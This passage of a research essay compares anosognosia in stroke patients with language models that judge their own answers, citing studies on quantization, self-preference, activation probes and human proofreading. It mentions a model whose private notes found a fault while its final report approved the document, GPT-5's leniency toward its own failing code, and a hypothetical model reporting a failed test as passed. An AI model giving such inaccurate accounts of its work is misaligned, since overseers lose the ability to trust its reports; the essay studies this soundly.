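Researchers have already applied the word anosognosia to language models, but for failures other than self-preference. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) studied *quantization*, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory and can make the model less capable. They used 240 wordings to ask four open models whether they had an anomaly, were quantized, or used 16, 8 or 4 bits per parameter. The answers were unreliable, and showing the models their own text didn't consistently help.

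A simple classifier could nevertheless tell the three versions of a model apart from its activations with almost 100% accuracy. From the models' text alone, it was right less than 40% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Training a small add-on enabled the models to report the number of bits correctly, but only for quantization methods used in the training. Izawa and colleagues compare the models to patients whose brains process a signal that never reaches their self-reports. They say the comparison fails in one respect, because the patients have lost monitoring circuits that used to work, whereas language models probably never developed any.

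Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, considers using the term *anosognosia* for a different failure but rejects it. Ten models reviewed long documents containing contradictions between distant sections. When five copies of a model each read only a part, their combined reports missed most of the contradictions that a single copy had found. In some of these runs, the model accurately described a structural fault in the document in its private notes but approved the document in its final report. Fukui, a psychiatrist, prefers *anosodiaphoria*, the term for patients who know about an impairment but seem unconcerned by it.

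Neither work is about a judge that favours its own text, and none of the self-preference studies described above draws the comparison. The analogy is useful for suggesting experiments, but nobody has tested whether the two phenomena share a mechanism.

### Matching the parts

The parallel is easiest to see when a model checks an answer it got wrong:

| Part of the account | Patient | Model checking its own answer |
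|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The movement predicted from the command | The belief that produced the answer |
| Evidence | The sight and feel of a still limb | The problem, the steps of the answer, and any test results or rival answer |
| Weighting | The prediction counts for more than the senses | The belief counts for more than the signs of an error |
| Comparison | The comparator | No known separate part; the verdict comes from the same network that wrote the answer |
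| Result | "I moved my arm" | "The answer is correct" |

The fourth row is probably the best reason to take the parallel seriously. It resembles Berti and colleagues' suggestion that the brain monitors movement with the same network that produces it. If so, damage to that network could impair both the movement and the patient's knowledge of it. Similarly, a false belief can lead a language model to give a wrong answer and then miss the error when it checks that answer.

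Models also show something like the behavior of a patient who denies paralysis but stays in bed. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) discusses classifiers that predict whether a model's answer is wrong from its activations on the words of that answer. For one model and one set of questions, such a classifier scored 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. A model may therefore contain information about its errors that its verdict leaves out. However, the classifier was trained on labelled answers, so part of its lead may come from having learned the task.

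The table lists the model's belief, rather than the familiarity of its wording, as the expectation because a patient's expectation is also about what happened. None of these theories explains patients' misjudgment of the arm by how familiar it looks. The parallel therefore fits the explanation from false beliefs better than the one from low perplexity.

### Where the parallel breaks

The most important difference is the size of the mismatch between prediction and evidence. The patient predicts movement and senses none, yet this large discrepancy somehow fails to correct the belief. When a judge reads its own answer, the words are mostly the ones it would have predicted, so its surprise is low and even a perfect comparator working on the text alone would find little wrong. Any mistake in the answer is a mismatch between the text and the world, which the judge can detect only with an independent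 source of information, such as a calculation, a test or a document.

A model that runs its program, receives a failed test result and reports that the test passed would be closer to the patient than a model that is lenient towards a program it has only read.

Some patients also seem to know what paralysis implies but fail to apply it to themselves. Marcel and colleagues found that some who overrated their own ability to walk answered more accurately when asked how well *the examiner* would walk "in your present state". By contrast, a model judge with a false belief about a library function would misjudge anyone's program that relied on it. The closest parallel among models is GPT-5's leniency towards its own failing code, but that may come from misreading a problem the same way when writing the code and when judging it.

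Seeing themselves from the outside can help patients recognize their paralysis. In one case, a woman with severe anosognosia watched a video of herself failing to use her left arm, and regained her awareness immediately and permanently. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (2025) found that video feedback and training on one's own errors were among the more promising treatments, although results varied widely. Language models get a similar outside view when they judge their own text in a new conversation, but it helps them much less. In Tsui's experiments, for example, small models corrected few of their own real errors even when the errors seemed to come from the user. Unlike the patient's video, a wrong answer shown to the model again adds no new information.

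In the false-hand experiment, patients misjudged the same still hand only when they had just meant to move it. A judge in a new conversation has no record of having meant to write anything, though within one conversation a model may be able to check a reply against its earlier internal state. To run a similar test on a model, researchers could let it prepare an answer, replace that answer with an equally wrong one, and see whether the model accepts the replacement more readily than if it had prepared nothing.

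A strong but otherwise normal expectation of being able to move would fade after enough failures, so theories of anosognosia have to explain why the patient's doesn't. A language model's repeated failures need no such explanation, because its parameters don't change between conversations. Past failures don't make later ones less likely unless a developer trains the model on them or puts them in the prompt. However, the model's text stays unchanged, so a judge can reread it, run it, or compare it with a source as often as the user likes, whereas a patient's attempt to move is over in seconds.

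Anosognosia is also a deficit relative to other people, since the patient has an injury and most people with the same paralysis know about it. Models have no such healthy standard. The closest thing to a control group is another model's equally wrong answer, and many judges favor their own wrong answers little or no more than those. Where self-preference does exist, it is usually a shift in how often the judge favors its own text, far from the flat conviction of a patient like CR.

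Models may even make the opposite error to that of patients, who keep denying their paralysis when a doctor points it out. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* reports that a model shown its own earlier answer becomes more confident in it, which fits the parallel. But it also reports that models give contrary advice more weight than the formula for rational updating does.

### People checking their own writing

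People who proofread their own work are a closer comparison, because they have no injury and, like a model judge, are reading text. In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (Daneman and Stainton, 1993), students were worse at finding errors in essays they had recently written than in essays by other people.

Writers probably miss their own errors because they know what they meant to say and read that instead of what is on the page. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to be the reason. In *Proofreading Familiar Text* (1983), Levy found that people were better at spotting spelling errors in a passage they had read beforehand. Daneman and Stainton likewise found that people proofread someone else's essay better when they already knew it. Readers who don't have to work out what a text means may have more attention for the letters.

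Familiarity can make a claim more believable, though. In Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino's *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), students rated how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and their average rating on a seven-point scale rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7. Ratings of new statements didn't rise in the same way. The effect is reliable but modest, and it concerns statements that the students mostly couldn't check from memory.

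The two sets of results suggest that the effect of familiarity depends on the task. It can help people find a misspelling but also make them more willing to accept a doubtful fact. If models were similar, a judge might be good at spotting errors of form in text that is predictable to it but bad at spotting false claims in it. But a text can be predictable to a model that has never seen it, so low perplexity isn't the same as having read the text before.

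Human writers also make two kinds of error that respond differently to rereading. A writer who accidentally leaves out a word knows how the sentence should go, and can find the gap by rereading slowly or the next day. But someone who believes that "accommodate" has one *m* can reread the page many times without noticing the mistake, and will miss it in a colleague's draft too. A language model's false beliefs are like the misspelling. A fresh reading with no memory of writing the text may help with the first kind of error, but correcting the second requires an outside source, such as a dictionary.
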